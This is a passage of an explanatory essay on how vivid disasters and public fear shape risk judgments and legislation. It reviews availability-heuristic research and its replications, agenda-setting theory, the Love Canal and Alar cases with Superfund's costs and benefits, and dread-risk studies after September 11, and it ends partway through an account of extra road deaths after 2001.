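# How Vivid Disasters and Public Fear Drive Lawmaking, from Love Canal to AI

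## How vivid events shape judgments of risk and reach the legislature

Many safety laws follow a disaster. A factory burns down or a river turns poisonous, the news spreads, the public demands action, and legislators vote on a bill that might otherwise have waited for years. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people judge such dangers, and political scientists have studied how problems get onto a legislature's agenda.

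The size of a harm poorly predicts how quickly lawmakers respond to it. On 15 March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Less than four weeks later, the country's parliament voted 119 to 1 to ban most semi-automatic firearms. Road crashes killed about 350 people in New Zealand that year but prompted no comparable legislation.

The *availability heuristic* is the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. When many people do this and hear one another's judgments, the result can be an *availability cascade*, a self-reinforcing process in which a perceived danger seems more plausible the more people talk about it.

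Emotion also shapes how people judge risk. Psychologists use the term *dread risk* for a danger that people feel is uncontrollable, involuntary and able to kill many at once. *Probability neglect* means reacting to how bad an outcome would be while paying little attention to how likely it is. The *identifiable-victim effect* is the claimed tendency to help one known victim more than an equal or larger number of statistical victims, who exist only as a figure in a forecast. Political scientists use the term *focusing event* for a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event that puts a problem on the political agenda.

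### Judging by what comes to mind

Of these ideas, availability has the longest experimental record. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) started from the fact that people recall members of a large class better and faster than members of a small one. Someone can therefore estimate how common divorce is in a town by how easily divorced acquaintances come to mind. This usually works, but it fails when something other than frequency, such as fame or drama, makes examples easy to recall.

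The theory assumes that people can sense how much they would recall without actually recalling it, so the two psychologists tested that first. They showed 42 participants grids of nine letters and gave them seven seconds to estimate how many words they could build from each grid in two minutes. For other grids, the participants actually built the words. Across the grids, the correlation between estimates and actual output was 0.96, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

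The best-known experiment used the letters K, L, N, R and V. For each letter, 152 participants judged whether it appears more often in first or third place in English words with at least three letters, and then estimated the ratio. All five letters are more common in third place. A typical text has twice as many words with K in third place as words that begin with K, but words that begin with K are much easier to think of. Of the participants, 105 chose first place for most of the letters, and the median estimate for every letter was two to one in favour of first place. The bias remained in a variant of the experiment in which Tversky and Kahneman paid people for accurate answers.

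Their study of famous names comes closer to what news coverage might do. Participants listened to a recording of 39 names of well-known people, one every two seconds. Some lists had 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women. The very famous included Richard Nixon and Elizabeth Taylor, and the less famous included William Fulbright and Lana Turner. When 99 people judged whether their list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the very famous names. Another 86 people wrote down the names they could remember, and on average they recalled 12.3 of the 19 very famous names and 8.4 of the 20 less famous ones.

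The chance of a particular war or accident can't be counted the way names on a list can. For such events, Tversky and Kahneman offered illustrations instead of experiments. A driver who passes an overturned car feels for a while that a crash is more likely. A person who has just watched a film in which a malfunction starts a nuclear war may feel the same about nuclear war. They suggested that when an event seems to have no precedent, people try to construct a story that leads to it, and if they can't think of a plausible one, they treat the event as close to impossible.

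The heuristic can therefore produce complacency as well as alarm. Tversky and Kahneman cited the geographer Robert Kates, who had studied how people on flood plains prepare for floods and found them "very much prisoners of their experience". They saw no need to worry about losses greater than those from the worst flood they had recently seen.

### How the experiments have held up

The letter study went into almost every cognitive psychology textbook, but hardly anyone repeated it for 25 years. Its weakness is the choice of letters. Twelve of the twenty English consonants are more common as the first letter of a word than as the third, and Tversky and Kahneman chose their five from the other eight. A participant who knew that most consonants are more common in first place, but knew nothing about K in particular, would have answered wrongly without trying to recall any words.

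Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased*, ran a broader test in German, using vowels as well as consonants and comparing the first and second positions in a word. To measure ease of recall, they gave one group of students ten seconds to write as many words as they could with a given letter in a given position, and asked another group to produce one such word as fast as possible. On both measures the first position was generally easier, which supports the premise of the original study. But across three studies, people's judgments of frequency mostly followed the true proportions, which ranged from about 10% in first position for C to 99% for G. If they had judged by ease, they should have said that nearly every letter was more common in first position. Their remaining error was to guess too high where the true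 figure was low and too low where it was high.

*Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016), a much larger replication, had mixed results. It repeated ten psychological effects at 20 sites in the United States and Canada and with an online sample. On the original question, 52% of participants (1,612 of 3,088) thought the first position was more common for most of the five letters, compared with 69% in 1973, and the standardised effect size fell from 0.82 to 0.09. Participants showed the predicted bias only for K and L, and for N they leaned correctly towards the third position. When the same participants estimated a ratio instead of choosing a position, the effect size was a moderate 0.50. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, records the outcome as a success and quotes only the ratio result. It would be fairer to say that the bias exists but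 is weaker and less uniform than the textbook account implies.

Tversky and Kahneman's theory also gives a special role to how easy it feels to recall examples, as distinct from how many a person finds. Later researchers tried to separate the two. In the standard design, which Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) describe in their pooled analysis of these studies, participants write down either six or twelve examples of their own assertive behaviour. In the original experiment, participants who wrote twelve had more evidence of their assertiveness but struggled to find it, and they rated themselves as less assertive than those who wrote six rated themselves. Weingarten and Hutchinson found a moderate effect across the literature, even after correcting for publication bias, the tendency for successful studies to be published more often than failed ones.

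Two large attempts to repeat the finding directly have failed. In 2021 Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer reran the assertiveness experiment with 661 people and found no effect on the ratings. *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?*, a post on the researcher's blog Replication Index, describes their study as the only registered replication, meaning that they committed to a plan before collecting data. The post also reports a failed replication in a national sample of 1,323 people and a reanalysis of the published experiments, which gave a result close to zero. Most direct replications did report success, according to the post, but their samples were as small as those of the original experiments. Its author acknowledges that a brief memory task may not shift people's settled views of their own character, so there could still be an effect on judgments about things they know less well.

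This dispute matters less for the politics of risk than for psychology. People might judge a risk by how easily they recall examples or by how many they recall, and a widely reported disaster supplies an example in either case.

In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked Americans to estimate the yearly deaths from 41 causes. They concluded that people overestimate dramatic killers, such as homicide and tornadoes, and underestimate quiet ones, such as diabetes and stroke. The newspaper they examined also gave disproportionate coverage to dramatic deaths. Homicide was 23% less frequent than suicide, yet the newspaper reported it 9.6 times as often and gave it 15 times the space. Scholars have cited these two findings together ever since as evidence that the media distort people's sense of risk through the availability heuristic.

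Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, formally tested the 1978 data together with two later datasets from Germany and Switzerland. Media coverage favoured dramatic deaths in all three countries, but people's estimates did so only in the American data. Across the three datasets, the evidence favoured, by about seven to one, the hypothesis that people misjudge dramatic and quiet causes equally badly. The cases people could recall from their own social circles predicted their estimates far better than media coverage did. On this reading, people rely on what comes to mind but discount what they have only seen in the news.

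The samples were small (74, 45 and 85 people), and Pachur compared rank orders, which can hide subtler distortions. The result also applies only to estimates of frequency. As Pachur notes, media coverage may still affect how worried people are and what they want on the public agenda. A voter can know that diabetes kills far more people than murder does and still want legislators to do something about murder. If that is common, vivid events lead to laws less by distorting estimates of frequency than popular accounts of availability suggest, and more by drawing attention and raising concern.

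### From the event to the bill

Legislators can deal with only a few problems at a time, however worried the public is. John Kingdon, an American political scientist, interviewed officials, lobbyists and researchers in Washington in the late 1970s to find out why some subjects received attention and others did not. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), Kingdon described problems, proposals and politics as largely independent streams. Specialists work on their favourite proposals for years, whether or not anyone in power is interested. A change of government or a crisis then opens a *policy window*, a short period in which advocates can attach a proposal to a problem that politicians want to be seen solving. Advocates who start drafting only when the window opens will probably miss it.

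Legislatures can act within weeks of a disaster partly because much of the work on a proposal may have been done years earlier. The law they pass may therefore not be one that would have prevented the disaster, because an existing proposal has an advantage over a better-suited one that has not been written yet.

Disasters vary greatly in how they affect the policy agenda. Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997). He defines a focusing event fairly strictly, as one that is sudden and rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at practically the same time. Because everyone learns of the event together, officials and industry lose the head start they normally have in deciding how to present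 a problem.

Even an event that meets every condition needs people to make use of it. In the United States, seismologists and engineers pressed for better earthquake preparation, and debate in Congress after an earthquake reflected their concerns. No comparable group lobbied about hurricanes, and Congress talked mostly about relief. Congress had argued since the 1970s over who should pay for oil spills. The *Exxon Valdez* spill of March 1989 broke the deadlock, but the Oil Pollution Act did not become law until August 1990.

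Road deaths fail nearly every part of Birkland's test. They happen a few at a time, in scattered places, and most make only local news. Ministers therefore don't have to explain on any particular day what the government will do.

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs proposed that public interest follows an *issue-attention cycle*. A problem exists for some time, known mainly to experts. Then a dramatic event brings public alarm, along with great confidence that society can fix the problem if it tries. People gradually learn how much money and personal sacrifice a solution would require, and interest declines as some get discouraged and others get bored. Another issue then replaces it. Attention to the old issue settles at a low level, though usually higher than before the cycle began, and the agencies and programmes that legislators created at the peak tend to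 survive.

Downs was generalising from American politics of the time, and his cycle is better read as a common pattern than as a rule that always holds. Support is greatest before the costs are clear, which gives advocates a reason to hurry but should worry anyone who wants legislators to weigh those costs.

### Are politicians any different?

Politicians might misjudge risks, although Kingdon's account of them as alert to opportunity does not require it. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave decision problems to several hundred serving legislators in Belgium, Canada and Israel and compared their answers with those of ordinary citizens. The politicians did no better, and on some problems they did worse. They were more prone to the sunk-cost fallacy, continuing to fund a programme because of money already spent that could not be recovered. Larger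 losses did not deter them, according to the researchers' summary in Good Authority, *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies*. They were also more inclined to stick with whichever policy the researchers had labelled the status quo.

Wording can also change how much risk politicians say they would accept. The classic test asks people to choose between two programmes against a deadly disease, one with a certain outcome and one a gamble. Some participants read how many lives each programme would save, while others read how many deaths would remain, but the underlying numbers are the same. People tend to choose the certain option in the first version and the gamble in the second. Sheffer and Loewen (2018), in *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, gave a modified form of the test to 440 local politicians across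 the United States, and the wording changed their stated preferences about risk.

A wider comparison by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer supports the same conclusion. He collected experiments that researchers had run in parallel on political elites and on the public. The two groups responded to the treatments in significantly different ways in only 19 of 162 comparisons. Guntermann and Lenz (2022) reanalysed the data in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* and found that this result survived many checks.

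Sheffer and colleagues list no test of availability among their results. Politicians probably share this habit of mind, since they share so many others with the public, but this is an inference. Legislators also don't have to be frightened themselves to vote for a law driven by fear. A politician who judges a danger accurately may still vote for the law because voters are alarmed, and observers can't tell from the vote whether the politician shared their fear.

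### Overreaction or learning

Passing a law soon after a disaster does not prove bias, because the disaster is also evidence about the risk. How much one more accident should change estimates of that risk depends on how much experience preceded it. Simple arithmetic gives a benchmark for the size of the change.

If a type of industrial plant has had one accident in 100 facility-years (a facility-year is one plant operating for one year), the simplest estimate of its annual accident rate is 1/100, or 1%. Another accident in the next facility-year raises the estimate to 2/101, or about 2%, roughly doubling it. An older type of plant with 100 accidents in 10,000 facility-years also has an estimated rate of 1%, but another accident in the next facility-year raises it only to 101/10,001, or about 1.01%.

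If there have been *k* accidents in *n* facility-years, an accident in the next one raises the estimated rate from *k*/*n* to (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1). When accidents are rare, that is a rise of roughly 1/*n*, so the shorter the record, the bigger the jump. A short record also leaves the true rate very uncertain. By the usual 95% standard, one accident in 100 facility-years is consistent with a true rate between about 0.03% and more than 5%, while a hundred accidents in 10,000 facility-years narrow the range to between 0.8% and 1.2%. The older plant therefore has a much better established *base rate*, meaning how often a harm occurs in the whole population over a given period, than the newer one.

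A strong reaction can therefore be reasonable when a hazard is new. The same reaction to another accident of a familiar kind needs further justification, such as the accident being far worse than earlier ones or happening in a way nobody had thought possible. The benchmark applies only to beliefs about how likely an accident is. Whether a rise from 1% to 2% justifies a particular law depends on how much harm each accident does and what the law would cost.

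Real cases seldom come with such tidy records. *Virgin Versus Experienced Risks* (Kousky, Pratt and Zeckhauser, 2010) describes the obstacles to revising beliefs about risk in these cases. Bayes' rule, the formal method for revising a belief, combines what a person believed beforehand with how well the new evidence fits each possible value of the risk. People rarely hold any prior belief about an event they never imagined, and they are bad at reconstructing one later. In a survey published in 2003, about 40% of law students said they had rated their own risk from terrorism higher before the attacks of 11 September 2001 than they did when surveyed. The number of past opportunities for disaster is also often unclear. For example, outsiders cannot work out how often terrorist plots succeed because they cannot count the plots that the authorities quietly stopped.

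Kousky and colleagues conjecture that people overreact to a kind of event they had neither experienced nor considered. For example, they might raise their estimate of its probability from 0.01% to 5% when the evidence justifies only 1%. Kousky and colleagues also conjecture that people adjust their estimates too little when a familiar kind of event happens again, because they assume the risk is already well understood.

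House prices around St. Louis, Missouri, partly fit the pattern. In 1993 the Missouri and Mississippi rivers flooded the land officially expected to flood about once a century and much of the land expected to flood once in 500 years. In the 500-year zones, where owners had received no official warnings and did not have to buy flood insurance, property values fell by 2% to 5% on average, whether or not the property had flooded. In the 100-year zones values barely changed, although many of those areas had flooded. Owners there had good reason to revise their view of the risk, since the flood was worse than any before it and two centuries of records are too few to estimate a once-a-century event reliably.

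The lack of movement in the 100-year zones is decent evidence of underreaction. The fall in the 500-year zones is weaker evidence of overreaction, because it shows only that buyers changed their minds. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2006) also found underreaction in *National survey evidence on disasters and relief*, which asked Americans to estimate their risk of dying in four kinds of natural disaster. Those who had lived through a disaster or came from a high-risk state gave higher estimates than others, but the increase was smaller than reasonable calculations would require.

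## Love Canal and Alar: how public alarm builds on itself

Alarm over Love Canal, a neighbourhood around an old chemical dump in Niagara Falls, New York, led to the main American law on abandoned waste sites. Love Canal was not a focusing event by Birkland's definition, because nothing sudden happened there. The waste had been in the ground for 25 years before most Americans heard of it. Love Canal is the main example in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. They explain how alarm can grow with little new evidence, and argue that in this case it led to a costly mistake.

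### From buried waste to Superfund

The canal was a trench that William Love dug in 1894 for a hydroelectric scheme and then abandoned. Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company filled it with about 21,800 tons of waste, including pesticides and solvents. It then covered the waste with soil and sold the land to the city's Board of Education for one dollar. A school and later houses were built beside the dump.

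Residents began complaining of smells in the late 1950s. Heavy rain in 1976 and 1977 raised the water table and brought some of the waste to the surface. A consulting firm recommended a clay cover and drains, but the city only put window fans in a few homes, according to CHEJ's *Love Canal Factpack*. Lois Gibbs, the residents' leader, later founded CHEJ.

The state health department began testing the air and soil in basements in March 1978. Gibbs, a local housewife, read about the dump in the newspaper that June and started going door to door with a petition. In early August the state health commissioner declared an emergency. He urged pregnant women and children under two to move away temporarily and told everyone to stay out of their basements. Gibbs demanded to know what the dump would do to everyone else if it could hurt pregnant women and young children. Within days President Jimmy Carter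 declared a federal emergency. Governor Hugh Carey, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed that the state would move the 239 families nearest the canal.

Two weak studies kept the alarm going. The biologist Beverly Paigen surveyed residents and reported high rates of birth defects, pregnancy disorders and other illnesses. A panel of five scientists later called the survey "literally impossible to interpret", according to *Love Canal, Three Decades Later*, a sceptical article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*. Then, in May 1980, someone leaked a federal study that found chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents. *Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2009) pointed out that the study had no control group, that it tested volunteers, and that the laboratory staff knew whose samples they were examining. That May, residents held two officials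 of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) hostage at the homeowners' association, and Carter soon ordered the relocation of about 700 more families.

In December 1980 Congress passed the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act, better known as Superfund. It provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up abandoned waste sites. The EPA had been drafting such a law before Love Canal made the news, so a proposal was ready when Kingdon's policy window opened. In polls at the time, 80% of Americans wanted prompt federal action.

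### A scare about apples

Kuran and Sunstein's second example, Alar, developed much faster. Apple growers used this chemical to keep fruit on the tree longer and improve its looks. About 1% of it was UDMH, which can cause cancer. In January 1989 Alar's manufacturer, Uniroyal, was halfway through a two-year study of rats and mice. Moderate doses of Alar had not changed the animals' tumour rates, but high doses of UDMH had raised them. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, extrapolated from these early results and estimated that about one in 4,200 exposed preschool children would develop cancer.

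The television programme *60 Minutes* presented the NRDC's estimate of the risk from Alar in front of a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones. Schools stopped serving apples, and one caller asked whether it was safer to pour apple juice down the drain or take it to a toxic waste dump. The EPA put the risk at one in 111,000, and later at one in 250,000, about a sixtieth of the NRDC's figure. By then demand for apples had collapsed, and growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months. Uniroyal stopped selling Alar in the United States before the end of the year, so the campaign achieved its aim without a vote in Congress.

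On these numbers, the public reaction was far out of proportion to the danger. Kuran and Sunstein also cite a United Nations panel that judged Alar harmless to people, but acknowledge in a footnote that other scientists defended the case against Alar. Withdrawing it may still have been sensible, since its benefits were modest and growers quickly found substitutes. Most of the cost came from the panic over apples, which a quieter withdrawal could have avoided.

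### How a cascade works

Kuran and Sunstein explain both episodes by combining two processes. In an *informational cascade*, people who can't judge a danger for themselves infer it from what others say. Most residents of Love Canal couldn't interpret a table of chemical readings, but they could see that their neighbours were frightened. In a *reputational cascade*, people who doubt the danger keep quiet or pretend to be alarmed to win approval. An official who privately thinks a dump is harmless may call for action to avoid seeming callous about sick children.

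The two processes reinforce each other. Someone who hears only alarm can't tell that some of it is feigned, and takes it as more evidence of danger. As more people speak up, examples of the danger become easier to recall and people grow more reluctant to voice doubts. A resident who at first thinks the press is overreacting meets fewer and fewer people who agree, and eventually wonders whether she has missed something obvious.

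A cascade can only happen if people differ in how readily they take alarm, so that each group's reaction can influence the next. If a disaster frightens millions of people at once and independently, Kuran and Sunstein don't call it a cascade, even if it leads to a law. They also stress that cascades can spread true beliefs and do good, and cite the civil rights movement as one example.

An *availability entrepreneur* is a person or group that publicises examples of a danger to start or steer a cascade. Gibbs and her allies decided to take a child's coffin and an adult's coffin to the state capitol to stay in the news. The NRDC planned to repeat its message through so many outlets that ordinary consumers could not avoid it. Kuran and Sunstein think that many such campaigners, perhaps most, believe their own warnings. Businesses also act as availability entrepreneurs when they publicise extravagant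 jury awards to win support for limits on lawsuits.

The reputational half of the theory is hard to test because it depends on what people privately believed. Kuran and Sunstein think it is clear that people hid their doubts at Love Canal, but they infer this largely from the pressures people faced. Even when people's public words differ from their private beliefs, their motive may not be selfish. In *Disaster Mythology and Availability Cascades* (2013), the law professor Lisa Grow Sun describes an emergency manager who knew that looting was rare but took conspicuous precautions against it during Hurricane Gilbert, because residents who feared looters might otherwise have refused to evacuate.

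### A worked example

An informational cascade can mislead people even when they all reason well. Suppose a site is either dangerous or safe, with even odds at first, and people announce their opinions one at a time. Each person has a private signal, such as whether their basement smells, that is right two times in three. A danger signal is twice as likely at a dangerous site (2/3) as at a safe one (1/3), so it doubles the odds of danger, and a safe signal halves them.

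| Person | Odds of danger from earlier announcements | Own signal | Odds after own signal | Announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 to 1 | Danger | 2 to 1 | Danger |
| Second | 2 to 1 | Danger | 4 to 1 | Danger |
| Third | 4 to 1 | Safe | 2 to 1 | Danger |
| Fourth | 4 to 1 | Safe | 2 to 1 | Danger |

The third person has a safe signal, but the odds still favour danger by two to one, so they are right to announce danger. They would have announced the same after a danger signal, so the fourth person learns nothing from the third announcement and starts from the same four-to-one odds as the third person did. Even if everyone from the third person to the hundredth had a safe signal, all 98 would announce danger.

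A cascade in either direction has a one in five chance of being wrong. The first two people both get correct signals with probability 4/9 and both get wrong ones with probability 1/9, so wrong cascades are a quarter as common as right ones. If their signals differ, the odds return to even and the process starts again with the next two people. If 101 people instead wrote down their signals privately and counted them, the majority would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

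The example assumes that signals are independent and equally accurate, and that everyone knows how accurate they are. It also assumes that people speak honestly and in turn, that they hear every earlier conclusion but none of the evidence behind it, and that anyone left with even odds follows their own signal. Real neighbours can do better by describing what they have seen. If the third person said "my basement is clean", later speakers could take that evidence into account.

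Such a cascade should also be easy to stop, because the odds each newcomer faces stay at four to one however many people have joined. If a public test that is right nine times in ten then indicates that the site is safe, the odds fall to four to nine, and even someone with a private danger signal should change their mind.

Love Canal was different. In 1980 a panel of experts appointed by Governor Carey endorsed none of the reports of serious illness, but this had little effect on the alarm. Residents may have distrusted a panel chosen by the state, or doubters may have been afraid to speak. Residents may also have had stronger evidence than in the example, since some could smell the chemicals.

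The example works without the availability heuristic, which Kuran and Sunstein add as a factor that amplifies alarm. Pachur found that people's social circles influence their estimates of risk more than media coverage does. This suggests that the heuristic amplified alarm more among neighbours in Niagara Falls than among television viewers elsewhere.

### Did the waste harm people?

A cascade can form around a real danger as easily as an imaginary one, so the theory can't show that the alarm was mistaken. Kuran and Sunstein argued separately that nobody had proved a significant risk from the contamination, "assuming it occurred". They wrote that follow-up studies had found no abnormal health trends, but their source was a booklet on unfounded health scares from the American Council on Science and Health.

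The contamination did occur. State tests found the highest levels of two chemicals in the homes nearest the landfill. Later tests of stored blood samples found higher levels of two other chemicals in people who had lived closest.

Love Canal's effects on health are less clear. In 1996 the state health department began tracing the 6,181 former residents it had interviewed between 1978 and 1982. *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2008) reports 725 deaths by the end of 1996, 4% more than expected from death rates in New York State outside New York City. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. Deaths from heart attacks were 39% above the state rate but no higher than in the surrounding county. Deaths from injuries, including accidents and suicides, were 41% above the state rate.

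Gensburg and colleagues found 304 cancer cases among 5,052 people, 5% fewer than expected. Bladder cancer was 44% more common than expected and kidney cancer 48% more common, but both findings were based on few cases. The data were consistent with a bladder cancer rate anywhere from slightly below normal to more than twice normal.

The clearest sign of harm was in births. Austin and colleagues (2011), in *Reproductive outcomes among former Love Canal residents, Niagara Falls, New York*, found significantly more premature births than expected among children born at Love Canal before the relocation. This gives some support to the health commissioner's early advice to pregnant women, though it does not prove that the chemicals caused the premature births.

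These studies rule out a large rise in overall deaths or cancers among the people traced, despite one television documentary's title calling the area a "killing ground", but they can't rule out smaller or rarer harms. Nobody had measured residents' exposure before 1978, and the researchers had no usable data on earlier cancers. Half of the people in the cancer study were 30 or younger when it began, so many cancers may have appeared only after 1996. The epidemiologist Clapp (2009) argued for further follow-up for such reasons in *The Love Canal Story Is Not Finished*. Scott (2008) reported that Gibbs called the work a "final whitewash" that covered too few health problems.

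The evacuation also makes it hard to treat the results as proof of a false alarm. It ended most people's exposure, so the later records can't show what would have happened if they had stayed. Officials in 1978 didn't have these records. They knew there were chemicals in basement air and had almost no experience of what such exposure does to families. In those circumstances, a strong reaction to a new hazard is easier to defend than two decades of spending on similar sites.

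### Was Superfund worth the money?

By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion to Superfund. Two economists, James Hamilton and Kip Viscusi, compared costs with benefits at 150 of its sites. According to Wilson Quarterly's *Superfund Waste*, they estimated that $2.2 billion of cleanup would prevent 731 cases of cancer, at about $3 million per case on average. But a few sites accounted for most of the benefit. At 101 of the 145 sites where cleanup would prevent any cancer, the cost was more than $100 million per case.

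One reason was that the EPA did not explicitly consider how many people a site endangered, as Viscusi and Hamilton (1997) noted in *The Benefits and Costs of Regulatory Reforms for Superfund*. The agency also gave people who might one day live near an empty site the same weight as people already exposed. Only 14 of the 150 sites had people living on them. The 1980 law required neither this method nor the strict cleanup standards that Congress added in 1986. The figures are therefore stronger evidence against how the programme chose and designed cleanups than against having a programme.

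Hamilton and Viscusi counted only prevented cancers as a benefit of cleanup. A critic in Issues in Science and Technology's *The Superfund Debate* objected that the main concern at mining sites, which are among the most expensive to clean, is often damage to the nervous system from lead. Other economists doubt that anyone can calculate the cancer benefits credibly, because each step of the calculation is so uncertain, from the chemicals present to the dose people receive.

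Birth defects allow a more direct test because they appear soon after exposure. In *Superfund Cleanups and Infant Health*, Currie, Greenstone and Moretti studied about 620,000 births around 154 sites in five states. They compared changes among mothers living within 2 kilometres of a site with changes among those living 2 to 5 kilometres away. After a cleanup, birth defects fell by 20% to 25% in the nearer group, or about two to three fewer per 1,000 births.

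This is good but not conclusive evidence of a benefit that wouldn't show up in a count of cancers. Currie and colleagues had no measurements of exposure and found little effect on low birth weight. Birth defects also fell no more at the most hazardous sites, where one would expect the greatest improvement. Infant deaths did fall at those sites, but the researchers thought the estimated drop was too large.

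House prices could reflect every benefit that local buyers care about, including ones nobody has measured. In 1982 the EPA scored the 690 worst candidate sites by how dangerous they were, but it had money to clean up only 400. In *Does Hazardous Waste Matter?*, Greenstone and Gallagher (2005) compared the neighbourhoods of the chosen sites with those of the 290 that narrowly missed out. They found almost no difference in house prices, rents or population by 2000, even though the average cleanup cost $43 million.

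Gamper-Rabindran and Timmins (2011), in *Does Cleanup of Hazardous Waste Sites Raise Housing Values?*, argued that this comparison missed the gains because it used median prices over wide areas and counted sites as treated once they were on the EPA's list, even if the cleanup was unfinished. When they looked at smaller areas and completed cleanups, they found that house values rose by 19% within 1 kilometre of a site and by 5.8% within 3 kilometres. Cassidy, Hill and Ma, in *Who Benefits from Hazardous Waste Cleanups?*, found similarly local gains from cleanups under a different federal law.

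The later results make it hard to argue that cleanups do nothing for people nearby, though a percentage rise in house values doesn't show that the gains exceed the cost. Prices also reflect the risk buyers perceive, which may differ from the actual risk. If a cascade has made buyers too afraid of a waste site, prices will rise when the fear subsides, even if the site was never dangerous.

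## September 11: dread and the neglect of probability

On 11 September 2001, al-Qaeda hijackers crashed four airliners in the United States and killed almost 3,000 people. Millions of people watched on television and became afraid within hours, whereas at Love Canal alarm had spread from neighbour to neighbour over months. The initial fear was therefore not a cascade by Kuran and Sunstein's definition. Within ten weeks, Congress voted to move airport screening from private companies to a new federal agency.

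Psychologists had been asking since the 1970s why some dangers frighten people more than others that kill far more often. Earlier in 2001, two researchers published experiments suggesting that people who fear an outcome pay little attention to how likely it is.

### How researchers measured dread

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr used statistical records to compare the risks and benefits of various activities, and concluded that people tolerate more risk when they take it by choice. For *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) instead surveyed members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands about 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power.

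Participants rated each hazard from 1 to 7 on nine qualities. They judged whether people took the risk voluntarily, whether they could control it, whether it was new, and whether it killed at once or after a delay. They also rated how well science understood the risk and, separately, how well the people exposed to it did. The last three qualities were whether it killed people one at a time or in large numbers, whether a mishap would probably be fatal, and whether people dreaded it at gut level.

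Many of these ratings were correlated. Hazards that seemed new, for instance, also tended to seem poorly understood. Factor analysis replaces such overlapping scales with a few underlying dimensions, and here two dimensions captured 80% of the variation. One was *unknown risk*, a danger felt as new, unobservable, delayed in its effects or poorly understood by science. The other was *dread risk*, which in 1978 consisted mainly of fatal consequences, mass death and gut-level fear. Lack of control and lack of choice were part of unknown risk in these data, but they became part of dread in later studies, and the usual definition of dread now includes them.

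In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) asked 75 Americans online about the same 30 hazards used in a 1978 study. People ranked the risks in much the same order as in 1978 (a correlation of 0.83), and the same two dimensions emerged, though dread now accounted for more of the variation.

Their ratings of flying and driving date from 2013 but bear directly on the autumn of 2001. Participants gave commercial aviation 6.0 out of 7 for killing many people at once and motor vehicles 4.1. They also rated aviation higher for gut-level dread (4.5 versus 2.6) and lower for personal control (2.7 versus 4.4). Yet a group of them judged motor vehicles to carry the greater overall risk of death, scoring them at 50 and commercial aviation at 34 on a scale that started at 10 for the least risky hazard.

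The 1978 result that matters most for legislation did not reappear. The original participants wanted the largest safety improvements for the hazards they considered riskiest, but Fox-Glassman and Weber found no reliable relationship of this kind. However, some of their figures are hard to believe, and the question may have confused people. One group wanted skiing to be 12 times safer on average but thought the risk from handguns was about right.

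In *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies* (2025), Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey tested 382 people on a revised list of hazards that included global warming and fake news. The two dimensions appeared again in the averages, but individual answers gave them only modest support. Diseases and vaccines fit the two dimensions less well. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) covered COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against them. Mass death, fatality and gut-level fear always went together, but lack of control and lack of choice formed a third dimension for half of the hazards.

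### What the averages hide

In *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, the Swedish psychologist Sjöberg (2002) objected that the model looks powerful only because researchers analyse averages. Dread and unknown risk together explain 60% of the differences in perceived risk in Fox-Glassman and Weber's averages, but according to Sjöberg, the model explains only about 20% of the differences in individual people's ratings.

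Both figures can be right. Suppose that a quarter of the variation in individual ratings comes from differences between hazards and the rest from personal quirks. If dread explains 80% of the differences between hazards, it explains 80% of a quarter, or 20%, of the variation in individual ratings. Averaging the answers of 75 people cancels out most of the quirks, cutting the variation they cause to a seventy-fifth, but leaves the differences between hazards intact. Dread then explains 77% of the variation in the averages.

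The averages better predict which hazards will alarm the public as a whole, which is what a legislator sees in an opinion poll, but they can't explain why one voter is frightened and another isn't.

A deeper problem is that a correlation between dread and perceived risk can't show which came first. Sjöberg thinks dread is probably the consequence: people who already believe that nuclear power is dangerous say they dread it. He also argues, in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, that newness has little effect on perceived risk and that researchers have measured dread badly. The standard question does ask whether "people" dread a hazard, not whether the respondent does. Fox-Glassman and Weber's results also cast doubt on the idea that people fear the unknown, since their participants gave lower risk scores to hazards that ranked higher on that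 dimension.

### Deaths on the road

People's behavior is better evidence of fear than their answers on a rating scale. Many Americans stopped flying after the attacks. Airlines' passenger miles were 20% lower in October 2001 than a year earlier, and still 12% lower in December. Driving is much more dangerous than flying the same distance, so anyone who drove instead took a greater risk.

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer tried to count the resulting deaths. His first analysis, *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, covered only the last three months of 2001. Science News' *9/11's Fatal Road Toll* reports that he found 353 more road deaths than the average for those months in the previous five years.

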